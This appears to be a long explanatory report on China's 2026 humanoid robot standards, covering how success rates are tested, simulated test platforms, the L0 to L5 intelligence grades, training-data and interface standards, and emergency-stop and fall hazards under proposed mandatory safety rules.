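A maker also has to show that its robot reaches the rate, which takes more trials than one might expect. Suppose a robot must succeed in at least nine of ten grasps to pass. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would pass 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would fail 26% of the time. The maker of the weaker robot could repeat the test until the robot passed.

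To show a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, a robot needs 29 successes in 29 trials. A robot with a true rate of 90% would do this less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the tester allows one failure, the robot needs 45 successes in 46 trials. For the 85% rate, 19 successes in 19 trials are enough.

But a robot with a true success rate of 95%, well above the requirement, would pass the 29-trial test only 23% of the time. A test fair to both the maker and the buyer would need a few hundred grasps, which is still practical for a robot that can run overnight.

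Buyers also need to know which objects the tester used and what counted as a success. Companies already disagree about simpler measures. In parcel sorting, for example, each company has its own way of counting how many items a robot sorts in an hour, according to E Lei. The reported figures also don't show whether the robot must act on its own or whether a person may steer it. A separate national standard on remote operation, which Gasgoo reports is open for public comment, could help distinguish the two.

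Much of this detail may have to come from a separate series of national standards on test methods for humanoid robots. The Securities Times reported that more than 200 people attended a meeting in Wuhan on 13 August 2026 to start drafting seven of these. They came from companies including Unitree, Xiaomi and Galbot, and from universities including Bamberg in Germany. The seven cover subjects similar to those of GB/T 48317, including general rules, perception, decision-making and motion control. If the work takes the usual 18 months, the test methods will be ready around February 2028, ten months after the requirements take effect. Until then, two makers that both report 90% may have measured it in different ways.

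### The simulated test

The simulation specification is meant to provide some of this common ground sooner. The Beijing Daily compares the platform to a virtual exam hall, where every company's robot faces the same scenes under the same rules, so that buyers can compare results across companies and dates.

In a typical simulated test, the maker supplies a digital model of the robot that includes the shape and weight of each part and the limits of each joint. The tester places the model in a virtual room and connects it to the software that controls the real robot. A physics program calculates, in very short time steps, how the robot and the objects around it move and touch. The tester can move a cup slightly or change the lighting and rerun the task thousands of times.

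Simulation solves the problem of too few trials. With 10,000 simulated grasps, a tester can measure a success rate of 95% to within about half a percentage point. Simulation also makes dangerous tests cheap, because a simulated robot can fall down stairs repeatedly without damage. A small company that can't afford a test hall could find out how its software compares with that of Unitree or UBTech.

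Simulation tests measure the digital model's performance, which can differ from the real robot's. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. Friction is hard to calculate accurately, and soft objects are harder still to simulate because they change shape as the fingers close. Real motors also heat up and wear, cameras get dirty, and signals arrive late. If a robot grasps 95% of objects in simulation and 80% in a real kitchen, running more simulations will only give the tester a more precise estimate of the simulated rate, not the real one.

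The gap probably matters least for planning a route across a room and most for grasping delicate objects, so a simulated pass at the 85% rate should count for less than one in route planning. A simulation also can't reveal that a worker glued a motor badly, as happened at Robotera, because every copy of the digital model is perfect.

If the test scenes are public and never change, a company could also train its robot's software on them until it scores well, without making the robot any better in unfamiliar rooms. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping some scenes secret or generating new ones for each test.

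CCTV reported that the specification would let companies evaluate robots in a credible and reproducible environment. A shared platform can make results reproducible by itself, but they are credible only if someone has checked them against real robots. The tester could run a few robots through the same tasks in a real room and see whether the ones that do best in simulation also do best there. A buyer could reasonably use the simulation to reject weak robots, then ask for a real trial of the rest.

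### The case for and against setting numbers early

Chinese regulators don't usually write standards this early in an industry's development. E Lei told the Beijing Daily that traditional industries tend to mass-produce first and add standards gradually. Here, the authorities wanted leading companies and research institutes to give the industry guidance from the start. He described the figures as minimum requirements that guide companies in a safe direction without limiting the range of technical approaches.

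He is mostly right about the figures that measure results. A maker can reach 90% with two fingers or five, and with a learned model or hand-written rules. The timing figures leave less freedom because they concern how the robot works inside. A wheeled humanoid at a workbench is in little danger of falling over and might do its job well with a whole-body cycle of 50 milliseconds, but it wouldn't conform. The limit could also be a problem for Wang He of Galbot, who wants to use a single model as both brain and cerebellum. Large models are slow, and one that needed more than 20 milliseconds for each calculation would need a faster controller underneath it, which would bring back the division that Wang hopes to remove.

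The drafters seem to have left room where designs differ most. The 15-kilogram load and the 1-millisecond joint loop are only recommendations. Requiring the 15-kilogram load would have excluded many small humanoids, including ones meant for teaching or for light work at home.

The objection that the numbers will age quickly is already partly true. The standard requires a top speed of 1 metre per second, but in August 2026 the Beijing centre's Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre race for large humanoids in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 metres per second. E Lei expects humanoids to take off in some uses between 2028 and 2030, when the figures will be two to four years old, and the regulator's general rules allow about five years before a review. The advice that Zhu Jie, a vice-president of AgiBot, gave in the Economic Information Daily in June about the AI committee's benchmark method also applies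 here. He said companies need to check standards in practice and keep improving them.

An out-of-date minimum requirement does limited harm, though. Makers can still build faster robots, and the main problem is that the minimum stops being useful to buyers because almost every robot meets it. The bigger danger is that a city or company writes "conforms to GB/T 48317" into a tender and assumes that this guarantees a capable robot. A maker whose robot hand succeeds 99% of the time would then have no advantage over a rival at 90%. Buyers could avoid this by asking each maker for its measured success rate and the number of trials. An out-of-date timing rule would be worse than an out-of-date minimum, since it could count against a better design that nobody had thought of in 2026.

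There is less evidence that the required figures favour the companies that helped write them. The drafters do have a commercial interest. Dobot's sales of humanoid and other embodied robots rose from 2.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 45.2 million a year later, the Economic Information Daily reported. Daimon was the only maker of camera-based touch sensors among the drafters of the perception standard, and Gasgoo reports that the drafting group built experience with such sensors into the standard. But the reported figures are low enough that a competent outsider should be able to meet them. The drafters' clearest advantage is that they knew which figures were under discussion long before the standards came out.

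Interface standards would be more likely to favour particular companies than performance targets, because any company can aim for a 90% grasp rate with its own technology, but a standard connector would force some companies to give up theirs. E Lei considers interfaces a basic problem for the new standards to solve, but none of the figures reported in the press are about interfaces.

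## Five industry standards and the L0 to L5 grades, November 2026

MIIT published five industry standards for humanoid robots on 16 November 2026, a month after the first national standards came out, and they took effect the same day. Two of them deal with interfaces, and the humanoid committee manages all five. 中金在线 gives their numbers and scope. The lead drafters below are those MIIT named in its draft plan of March 2025, when it proposed the projects.

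| Standard | Subject | What it covers | Lead drafters named in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SJ/T 12353 | Training grounds | Planning, building and running them | Shanghai innovation centre, Leju, Fourier |
| SJ/T 12354 | Training data | Management from collection to destruction | Shanghai innovation centre, Leju, Fourier |
| SJ/T 12355 | Intelligence grades | Levels L0 to L5, based on four dimensions | Chinese Institute of Electronics, Beijing and Shanghai innovation centres |
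| SJ/T 12356 | Integrated electric joints | Interfaces, performance measures, tests | Beijing innovation centre, UBTech, Xiaomi's robot company |
| SJ/T 12357 | Dexterous hands | Design, testing, evaluation, delivery | Shanghai AI Research Institute, China Academy of Industrial Internet, Inspire Robots |

All five projects predate the humanoid committee, so they are weak evidence of how quickly it can write a standard from scratch. MIIT first proposed them under its AI committee with a 12-month schedule, but publication took 20 months from the draft plan. The grading standard moved quickly at the end. *产业碎片化催生“通用语言”需求，Arm推出机器人能力分级框架* (李, 2026) reports that it had only reached the review stage on 10 September, and MIIT published it nine weeks later.

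The investor news site 中财网 called the five standards mandatory, which is wrong. MIIT's plan lists all of them as recommended.

### Joints and hands

An integrated electric joint combines a motor, gears, sensors and drive electronics in one housing. SJ/T 12356 sets common interfaces, performance measures and test methods for a humanoid's core joints, such as those in the trunk and legs. No figures from the standard have appeared in the press.

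If 20 companies supplied joints to China's 140 or so makers of complete humanoids, and every pairing needed its own bolts, plugs and command format, there would be up to 2,800 combinations to engineer. With one interface, each of the 160 companies would have to adapt only once. E Lei of the Beijing innovation centre told the Beijing Daily that with common interfaces, parts makers wouldn't have to study each company's complete machine.

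Performance measures need common tests because makers can describe the same joint in very different ways. Suppose a 1.5-kilogram joint turning at 5 radians per second can sustain a torque of 60 newton-metres all day, or 120 for a second before it overheats. Power is torque times speed, so the joint delivers 200 watts per kilogram continuously and 400 at its peak. Both figures are correct, but a customer who compares one maker's peak figure with another's continuous figure will choose badly. A test method can fix the duration, temperature and load, so the parts maker can run the test once and send every customer the same report.

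The same change makes suppliers easier to replace. Analysts summarised by 中财网 expect robot makers to compare prices and choose suppliers faster once the interfaces match. That favours companies that can make consistent joints cheaply over those that kept their customers because switching was too much trouble.

The standard for hands is meant to fix the mismatched interfaces that make hands slow to integrate into robots. Its title covers embodied AI as well as humanoids, which the 2025 proposal did not, so the standard should also apply to a hand on a fixed factory arm. Inspire Robots was the only hand maker among the three lead drafters in the 2025 plan. If the standard prescribes a particular connector, rival hand makers have reason to check whether it resembles Inspire's. They may also encounter a second standard, which Tianjin's robot industry association published in June 2025 to grade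 how well dexterous hands operate.

### How companies collect, check and delete training data

A robot training ground is a hall with settings such as mock kitchens, shop shelves or assembly benches, where people guide robots through tasks and record what the robots sense and do. SJ/T 12353 covers the hall's zones and layout, equipment, data collection, communication networks and safety. The hall should support a loop in which staff collect data, train a model on it, test the model in simulation and then test it on a real robot. Failures on the real robot can guide what they record next.

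SJ/T 12354 covers the data itself. Xing Boyang, who directs research and development at the Shanghai innovation centre, explained the need for common rules in an interview that Tongji University published in January 2025. He said that training data runs to terabytes, and that companies waste labour and computing power if they collect it before agreeing on a format.

The standard names the stages that a recording goes through. With a robot that is learning to pick up a cup, they might look like this:

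1. In collection, a worker steers the robot by remote control while it records camera images, joint angles and forces.
2. In preprocessing, software lines up these recordings in time. If the images lag by 50 milliseconds and the hand is moving at half a metre per second, they show the hand 2.5 centimetres from where the joint angles put it.
3. In labelling, someone marks where the reach, the grasp and the lift begin, and whether the grasp succeeded.
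4. In quality evaluation, a checker looks for missing images, wrong labels and near-identical recordings.
5. In storage, transmission and circulation, the owner keeps the recording or passes it to another company, with a record of where it came from.
6. In use, engineers train a model on it.
7. In destruction, the owner deletes it.

Security and privacy requirements apply throughout. According to 中金在线, the standard should help data formats, labelling rules and quality checks gradually become uniform, so it probably does not require everyone to use one file format immediately.

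Deleting a recording completely is difficult. If a care home resident appears in the background of one and asks the company to remove it, the company has to find every copy, including any it has sold. Deleting the copies does not undo the recording's effect on models already trained on it. The standard's rules on tracing data should at least help the company identify those models, but the published summary does not say whether the company would have to retrain them.

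A quality check can confirm that a dataset is complete, but a company buying the data also needs to know how hard the recorded tasks were. The Shanghai AI industry association tried to grade this in a draft for household data, 上海市人工智能行业协会's *人形机器人数据集应用 第1部分* (2025). It grades a dataset from L1 to L5 on six dimensions:

- how complex the scene is
- how delicate the handling is
- how long the chain of tasks is
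- how much understanding the task needs
- how hard the data is to collect
- how safely the robot can work around people

An odd number of trained assessors, at least three, review documents, interview people and compare the evidence with the criteria. Their report must describe the data, equipment and surroundings in enough detail for someone else to repeat the assessment.

### What the grades measure

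SJ/T 12355 grades a humanoid's intelligence from L0 to L5. It grew out of the association standard that the Chinese Institute of Electronics released in May 2025, the Beijing innovation centre told 李. Both use the same four dimensions, which China Daily explained when the association standard came out:

- **Perception and cognition:** taking in information about the surroundings and the robot's own state, and reasoning about it.
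- **Decision and learning:** planning tasks and adjusting decisions in different environments, with methods such as large models and imitation learning.
- **Execution:** controlling the joints and hands, keeping balance, navigating and carrying out complex actions.
- **Collaboration and interaction:** working safely, naturally and efficiently with people, other robots and the surroundings.

The association standard had 22 primary indicators, a general safety baseline and a guide to which levels suit typical uses. Its levels began at L1, and the industry standard adds L0, probably for machines with no intelligence of their own, such as a robot that replays a recorded dance.

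The published descriptions of SJ/T 12355 do not set out what a robot must do to reach each level. Two related scales give some idea. Peng Zhihui of AgiBot proposed one in May 2026 in which robots at L1 and L2 mostly follow rules or assist with particular skills, and from L3 a robot can act autonomously across a whole setting. The Shanghai draft on household data, which cites the association standard, is more concrete. Its examples for three of the six dimensions include these:

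| Level | Understanding | Handling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Obeys an order to close the window | Rinses a thick steel pan | Works behind a barrier |
| L2 | Sees dirty dishes and washes them | Puts a plastic ruler on a desk | Recognises people nearby and stops after a collision |
| L3 | Sees leftovers and an open fridge, and puts the food away | Folds clothes and stacks them | Anticipates a kitchen fire and can shut off the gas |
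| L4 | Asks what the owner means by "that stuff over there" | Untangles and sorts electric cables | Avoids moving people and objects at a crowded party |
| L5 | Makes a home feel cosy by choosing the lighting, music and layout | Washes and dries a stemmed wine glass | Foresees a fall in the bathroom and lays a non-slip mat |

Verbal descriptions like these leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. The same draft puts a stemmed glass at L5 in its general examples but delicate wine glasses at L3 in its detailed list for washing dishes. A number would be a better criterion, such as how many glasses out of a hundred the robot washes without breaking them.

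### Grading an uneven robot

The Shanghai draft also grades bed-making. It is meant for datasets rather than robots, but it offers a rough way to grade the Galaxea AI robot that made a bed in an untidy room after a spoken request in 2025. The robot gets L1 for understanding, because obeying an order to make the bed is the draft's example of that level. The scene could be anything from L2, for a few scattered clothes, to L5, for a chaotic room with bedding all over the floor. The task chain would be L1 if the robot only spread the sheet, and L3 if it also put on the pillowcases and arranged the quilt. The safety level would depend on what the robot did when someone walked up to it. Its overall level would be as hard to settle as a dataset's.

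The Beijing centre's Tiangong Ultra is probably even more uneven. It won the 100 metres in August 2026 and also set records in the 400 metres and the standing high jump. These results are good evidence of balance and joint control, which belong to execution, but they are not evidence that it can work with people. E Lei told the Beijing Daily that the next job is to turn running fast into working steadily.

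Suppose such a robot scored 4 for execution, 2 for perception, 2 for decisions and 1 for collaboration. There are three obvious ways to grade it:

- Take the lowest score, which makes it L1.
- Take the average, 2.25, which makes it L2.
- Publish all four scores and give no overall grade.

The reports on SJ/T 12355 do not explain how it combines the four scores into one grade. Averaging is the worst choice for safety, since good walking can offset poor behaviour around people. Taking the lowest score avoids that, but a factory that keeps its robots behind a fence might then reject a suitable one. Either way, a single grade loses most of the information. Four dimensions with six levels each allow 1,296 combinations, and 175 of them come out as L2 under the lowest-score rule. Buyers would do best with all four scores, plus a minimum collaboration score wherever the robot will meet people.

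### The example of driving automation

China Daily reported that the 2025 association standard borrowed from the car industry's grades for autonomous driving. Richard Grisenthwaite, chief architect of the British chip designer Arm, named the numbered driving levels of SAE, an engineering society, as the model for a common language in robotics.

SAE's six levels, from 0 to 5, describe how a driver and a car share the work of driving. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a defined area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. The levels apply to a particular driving feature while it is in use and do not measure how well the car drives.

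Carmakers' marketing obscured the differences between levels. Tesla sold a system called "Full Self-Driving" that drivers had to supervise constantly, as at Level 2. Chinese carmakers advertised "L2+" and even "L2.9", which are not SAE levels. Level 3 changes who has to watch the road, so there is no gradual path to it from Level 2, but a customer could easily take "L2.9" to mean that the car was almost there. In April 2025, MIIT told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car whose driver assistance had been on shortly before the impact.

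Robot makers could repeat these mistakes. A maker could label a humanoid "L3+" to make it sound better than L3, although SJ/T 12355 has no such grade. It could also earn L3 for sorting parcels in a tidy warehouse and print the grade on a robot it sells for homes. Customers would be less likely to misunderstand a grade if the maker had to publish it with the task, the setting, the software version and the name of the tester. The software version matters because an update can change a robot's level.

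The robot grades are harder to design than the driving levels, which all concern one activity and differ mainly in who is responsible for it. A humanoid might wash dishes, carry boxes and talk to a patient, so a grade has to combine largely unrelated skills.

### The AI subcommittee's projects

The national AI subcommittee, SC42, is working on many of the same subjects for embodied AI of any shape. After the February meeting SESEC listed its projects and their progress:

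| Status | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Open for comment | Embodied AI systems, large-model systems, data-generation platforms |
| Drafting | Data quality, training grounds, trustworthiness, evaluation, application framework and interfaces |
| Marked "Canceled" | Grades of intelligence |

All nine are guidance documents. CESI, the institute that runs SC42's secretariat, also had two industry standards of its own awaiting approval, one on data collection and one on embodied AI systems, and a third in development. Gasgoo reported in October that another national standard, on humanoid datasets for whole-body operation, was open for comment. A company that sells robot data may therefore have to compare its records with four or five documents. It can probably manage this if the documents use the same terms, since the recordings needn't change.

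The project on trustworthiness covers a subject that none of the five November standards mainly addresses. In AI standards, the term usually includes reliability, security and whether people can understand why a system acted as it did. A robot could reach a high level of intelligence and still be untrustworthy. For example, it might usually work out that a resident wants water and carry it over skilfully, but sometimes walk into furniture for reasons nobody can determine from its logs.

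SC42's grading document was most likely not cancelled for good, although SESEC's table lists it as cancelled. In September the Beijing innovation centre told 李 that a national project on grading embodied AI was still moving forward. On 21 October Gasgoo reported that a guidance document with almost the same title had reached the approval stage. Gasgoo's article promotes Daimon Robotics, which helped draft the document, but Daimon had little to gain by inventing the document's status. SESEC may have made a mistake, or SAC may have cancelled the first project and approved a replacement. The document does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

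CESI's benchmark, EIbench, is a set of tasks with rules for scoring them. A grading scheme needs benchmark results, such as the share of tasks a robot completes, as evidence for sorting robots into levels. CESI had released only the first version of EIbench by the time of SESEC's report, which does not list the benchmark's tasks. The test method from MIIT's AI committee, in force since June, could make such benchmarks easier to compare. Wei Kai, whose institute runs a rival benchmark, told the Economic Information Daily that the method would help customers choose products and keep bad ones from driving out good ones.

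### Two grades for one robot

If SC42's document comes out as expected, a humanoid in China could have two official grades of intelligence. It could have several unofficial ones as well:

| Scale | Date | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai guideline for humanoid robots | January 2025 | L1–L4 |
| Shanghai guideline for embodied AI | January 2025 | G1–G5 |
| Chinese Institute of Electronics | May 2025 | L1–L5 |
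| AgiBot | May 2026 | L1–L5 |
| Arm | September 2026 | RL0–RL5 |
| SJ/T 12355 | November 2026 | L0–L5 |

A requirement of "L3 or above" in a tender could refer to any of four of these scales. L3 is one level below the top on the first scale and two levels below on the other three, so a city would need to cite the standard's number as well as the level.

Hu Yanping of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics told Li that whoever leads the drafting of a scale gets a chance to make its technical approach an option for the industry. That might explain why there are so many scales. Arm said it did not want to compete with existing standards. Its scale adds a link between each level and engineering needs such as response time, memory, power and where the computing takes place, which would help someone choosing a chip.

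The two official schemes differ in scope, and some buyers may have a use for both. A hospital that has already decided to buy a humanoid could compare models with SJ/T 12355. A warehouse choosing between a humanoid and an arm on wheels would need a scheme that covers both, as SC42's should. If a humanoid gets L3 under one scheme and L2 under the other, the maker will advertise the L3, and the buyer won't know whether the robot did worse on the second test or the second test was harder. MIIT's draft guide calls for common methods of grading humanoids, and a published table converting one set of levels into the other would be a cheap first step. If the two schemes also accepted the same test results, makers would not have to pay for testing twice.

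A factory would need more than either grade to place an order. In the planning template on the Beijing government's website, the robot that plugs test connectors into battery packs must, in addition to its 99% success rate, identify parts correctly at least 98% of the time, position the plug to within half a millimetre and half a degree, and finish each operation within 15 seconds. A robot that only just met these figures would handle 240 operations an hour and fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. The factory could plan for those failures by keeping a technician nearby, but it could not work out how many to expect from a grade.

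## Physical safety and the proposed mandatory standards

The technician in that battery factory would work within reach of the robot, and a high success rate with connectors doesn't show that the robot won't hurt anyone. China has no mandatory safety standard for humanoid robots in force. On 2 December 2026 MIIT proposed nine, which are still projects and are open for comment until 9 December. The one on mechanical safety may be the hardest to write, because the usual way to make a robot safe is to cut its power, which makes a two-legged robot fall over.

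### The emergency-stop problem

When someone presses the emergency stop on an industrial arm, the motors lose power and brakes clamp the joints, holding the arm in place. Springs close the brakes and electricity keeps them open, so they clamp even if the software has crashed.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If it loses power, its knees fold or its whole body topples onto whatever is beside it. Locking the joints with brakes doesn't solve the problem, because a robot stopped in mid-step with its weight outside its feet still falls.

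IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- **Category 0:** the power goes off immediately.
- **Category 1:** the machine comes to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A humanoid could achieve a category 1 stop by kneeling or sitting before switching off, but kneeling takes a second or two and depends on the balance software, which may be what has failed. Standing still with the motors on is gentler, but it is a category 2 stop, which doesn't count as an emergency stop.

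One answer is a second, simpler controller that only lowers the robot to the floor. It would have to be extremely reliable. The safety functions of industrial robots typically have to reach performance level d under ISO 13849-1, which allows one to ten dangerous failures in ten million hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the controller fails less than once in a million hours, a maker would need about three million hours without a failure, or four months with a thousand robots running day and night. Engineers normally avoid such tests by keeping safety circuits simple enough to analyse part by part, but this is hardly possible for a balance controller trained with machine learning.

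A humanoid on a wide wheeled base avoids most of this problem. It stays balanced without its motors, so cutting the power is usually safe unless the robot is on a ramp or holding something heavy at arm's length.

### How much energy a fall releases

A robot's kinetic energy is ½mv². A 60-kilogram robot has 7.5 joules at 0.5 metres per second, the top speed that the October standards suggest near people, and 30 joules at 1 metre per second. If the robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres, gravity releases mgh = 60 × 9.8 × 0.6, or about 350 joules. That is roughly 47 times its kinetic energy at the lower speed and 12 times that at the higher speed. A speed limit therefore does little to reduce the larger hazard of a fall, although a slow robot may fall less often.

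ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, can help relate these numbers to injury. It allows a brief blow to the chest of up to 280 newtons and treats the chest as a 40-kilogram mass behind a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If a rigid robot walks into someone at speed v, the peak force is v√(μk), where k is the stiffness and μ combines the two masses. For a 60-kilogram robot, μ = (60 × 40)/(60 + 40) = 24 kilograms. At 0.5 metres per second, the force is about 390 newtons, so the robot would have to slow to 0.36 metres per second to meet the limit.

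Padding as soft as the chest halves the combined stiffness and raises the permitted speed to 0.51 metres per second. By this rough measure, the suggested limit of 0.5 is about right for a padded humanoid and somewhat too high for an unpadded one.

In a fall, the floor and the robot's joints would absorb much of the energy. But even if only a tenth of the 350 joules went into someone's chest, the same spring model gives a force of about 1,300 newtons, nearly five times the limit. The specification sets no permissible force for a brief blow to the head, and a standing robot could easily hit a seated person there.

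People would also have little time to move out of the way. In the pendulum model, a robot leaning by 5 degrees reaches 30 degrees in about three-quarters of a second. An alert adult might step back in that time, but a care home resident probably couldn't. Making robots smaller would help more than most other measures. A 35-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.4 metres releases about 140 joules, well under half as much.

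### Incidents near people

The public knows about dangerous humanoids mostly from phone videos and one lawsuit. None of the three cases below involved a reported serious injury.

In February 2025 a Unitree H1 at a festival in China lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and staff pulled it back. The organisers called it a robot failure, while commentators described it as an attack. A stumble would look much the same as an attack on video, and nobody seems to have published a detailed account of the cause.

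The cause is clearer in the second case. In July 2025 Cix Liv, who runs the American robot-fighting company REK, posted a video of another H1 thrashing its arms and legs while it hung from a gantry with people close by. Liv said the team had run a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such a program relies on the floor pushing back against the feet. Without a floor its corrections had no effect, so it probably kept making larger ones. Cutting the power was the right response because the gantry held the robot up. If the robot had been standing next to someone, cutting the power could have made it fall on them.

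The third case is disputed. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure called the allegations false and said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. An outside laboratory could settle how strong the robots are in an afternoon with a force sensor, but no rule required Figure to publish such a test.

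Security researchers have also found network vulnerabilities in commercial robots that could let an outsider take control of them.

### What the older international standards cover

Three sets of ISO standards already deal with robots near people:

| Standard | Robots covered | Main protection | Difficulty with a biped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, revised in 2025 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | Fences, interlocked gates, stops | A stop that cuts power can cause a fall |
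| ISO/TS 15066 (2016), largely absorbed into the 2025 revision | Industrial robots that share a space with workers | Limits on speed, distance and contact force | The contact limits were meant for arms, not falling bodies |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal-care robots: mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers | Assessment of hazards such as collision, instability and batteries | It treats instability as a hazard but was not designed around walking humanoids |

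Of these, ISO 13482 comes closest to covering a humanoid in a care home. A maker could use much of it unchanged, because hazards such as battery fires are the same whether a robot has legs or wheels.

The methods for shared workspaces are harder to apply to humanoids. One makes the robot slow down or stop before a person can reach it. The calculation normally assumes the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. If a humanoid needs two seconds to kneel, the person covers 3.2 metres in that time and the robot may move up to another metre. The robot would have to start kneeling when the person was more than 4 metres away, even without allowing for the length of its arms. A warehouse might have that much room, but a robot in a bedroom would have to kneel most of the time.

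### ISO 25785-1

In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which includes legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. Makers of legged robots such as Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics have taken part. ISO does not appear to have published the standard by early December 2026, and its projects can take three years, so 2028 is a realistic publication date. The standard won't apply to homes or care homes because its scope is industrial.

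ISO's project classifies robots by how they stay upright, while the Chinese projects classify them by whether they look human. ISO's approach is better for preventing falls. A humanoid on a heavy wheeled base doesn't have to keep its balance the way a biped does, while a two-wheeled balancing robot with no head or arms can still fall over when it loses power. The Chinese drafters could get the same benefit by setting different requirements for bipeds and wheeled humanoids within one standard.

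### China's safety work from February to November

The humanoid committee's first step was a non-binding statement of intent. According to SESEC, the committee released an Initiative on Ensuring the Safe Development of the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Industry at the HEIS meeting in February. Press accounts give the initiative's title but not its commitments. Such initiatives can show companies which rules are coming.

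A framework for safety standards followed in July. Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat told Yang that the framework's guiding idea was to combine active and passive safety throughout a robot's life, across all its technology and in every setting where it works. It aims to make risks identifiable, limit robots' behaviour and make responsibility traceable.

Yin did not define active and passive safety, but carmakers use the same terms. In cars, active safety prevents accidents, as brakes do, and passive safety reduces the harm when they happen, as airbags do. For a humanoid about to fall near a person, active measures would be to detect the person, regain balance or fall away from them. Passive measures would include padding, rounded edges, low weight and joints that give way under load.

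A robot needs both, because active safety depends on sensors that can fail. Reflections and dust can disrupt a robot's perception in factories, according to Xinhua, and a robot that doesn't detect a worker won't try to avoid one. Padding works without sensors, but its protection depends on its thickness. Padding that absorbs 350 joules over 2 centimetres exerts an average force of 17,500 newtons, compared with 3,500 newtons over 10 centimetres. Few makers will want to add 10 centimetres of foam to a humanoid, so the drafters can't rely on padding alone.

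Yin said the committee would next write mandatory safety guidelines and "red-line" standards for the main risks. It wants to base market access on built-in safety, so makers would have to design safety into the robot from the start. The planned accident database could do the most good in the short term. If it had existed in 2025, engineers at other companies might have learned why the H1 lurched at the festival. The database would also need to include near misses, since the same fault can make a robot fall in an empty corridor or on a nurse. Makers will be reluctant to report near misses if the reports can count against them when they apply for market access. Aviation regulators address this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes, and the committee could do something similar.

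The Ministry of Science and Technology addressed stopping directly in ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots, issued on 30 November. Developers should build in human control so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). For a biped, these need to be separate functions. "Suspend" could mean standing still with the motors on, and "terminate" could mean kneeling and then switching off. The guidelines don't specify how to engineer these functions.

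### The nine proposed standards

*Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) lists the subjects of all nine projects in MIIT's notice. Detailed reports have mostly covered the ethics project, so for the other eight, the second column below is inferred from the project's subject.

| Subject | Likely scope |
|---|---|
| Electrical safety | Electric shock, short circuits, battery fires |
| Mechanical safety | Crushing, pinching, collisions, falls |
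| Chargers | Shock and overheating during charging |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Whether interference upsets the robot, and whether the robot disturbs other devices |
| Cryptography | Encryption of commands, software updates and stored data |
| Sensitive personal data | Collecting, keeping and deleting data such as faces and health details |
| Data recording | Records for investigating accidents |
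| Whole-machine management | Probably identity, registration and records from factory to scrapping |
| Ethics | Limits on how robots treat the people they work with closely |

Electrical safety and chargers are the easiest places to start, because regulators have long experience with batteries in cars, scooters and phones. A one-kilowatt-hour battery stores 3.6 million joules, about 10,000 times the energy released when the robot falls. A fall may also crush the battery. Testing the battery only on a bench would miss this hazard, so the electrical and mechanical drafters should agree on a drop test for the whole robot.

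The drafters will also have to decide which group covers the emergency stop. The rules for stopping ordinary machines are partly electrical, but stopping a humanoid also has mechanical consequences, because the robot can fall. If the electrical and mechanical groups each left the matter to the other, a robot could meet both standards and still fall on someone nearby during an emergency stop.

Poor electromagnetic compatibility could lead to injury. A radio signal that corrupts a joint's position reading could make a robot's arm jerk, and in a hospital the robot's motors could disturb bedside equipment. Cheung predicted standards on both electromagnetic resilience and cryptography, though regulators commonly set electromagnetic rules for civilian electrical goods too.

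Data recording could settle some of the arguments about blame that Xie Shaofeng, the committee's chairman, raised in June. China has required event data recorders in new models of passenger car since 2022, and a humanoid could carry something similar. Recording the position, speed and torque of 30 joints 200 times a second, at four bytes per value, would produce 72 kilobytes of data a second. The last 30 seconds before a fall would take up only about 2 megabytes. Camera images need far more space, but the joint record alone could show whether the robot tripped, lost power or carried out a bad command. The record should also include the software version and whether anyone had pressed stop.

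The proposed mandatory standard on whole-machine management could turn "no code, no market access" into law if it includes the identity code. Xinhua reported in June that Fan Bin, an official in MIIT's science and technology department, wanted the code to play a larger part in managing robots where they are used. He also wanted more detailed standards for managing robots over their full life cycle.

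### What the mechanical standard has to decide

A mandatory requirement has to be verifiable, so the drafters need a test that two laboratories can run with the same result. Wording such as "The robot shall stop safely" would not be enough.

A laboratory could press the stop button at many points in the robot's stride, with and without a load, and on flat and sloping floors, then count the falls and measure the force on a dummy standing nearby. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of stops end in a fall, the robot would have to complete 299 stops without falling. The laboratory could do that in a day or two, because a robot that doesn't fall doesn't damage itself.

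One argument for waiting is that legged robots are changing quickly, and a bad mandatory rule does more harm than a bad voluntary one because makers can't ignore it. If the drafters copied the simplest rule for industrial arms and required every emergency stop to cut power at once, they would make bipeds more dangerous, since most fall without power. If they required robots to stay upright without power, they would in effect ban most bipeds and leave the market to wheeled robots. That might be the right rule for nurseries, where wheeled robots can do most of the same work, but it would make little sense for disaster sites with stairs and rubble.

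The standard could avoid both mistakes by limiting the force a robot may exert on a person when it stops, falls or walks into them. Each maker could then meet the limit with wheels, padding, lower weight or better balance. Robots that work only behind a fence could have a looser limit. A force limit would also stay useful longer than a rule about controller design, because it would depend on the strength of human bones, which does not change as robots develop.

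### When the standards could take effect

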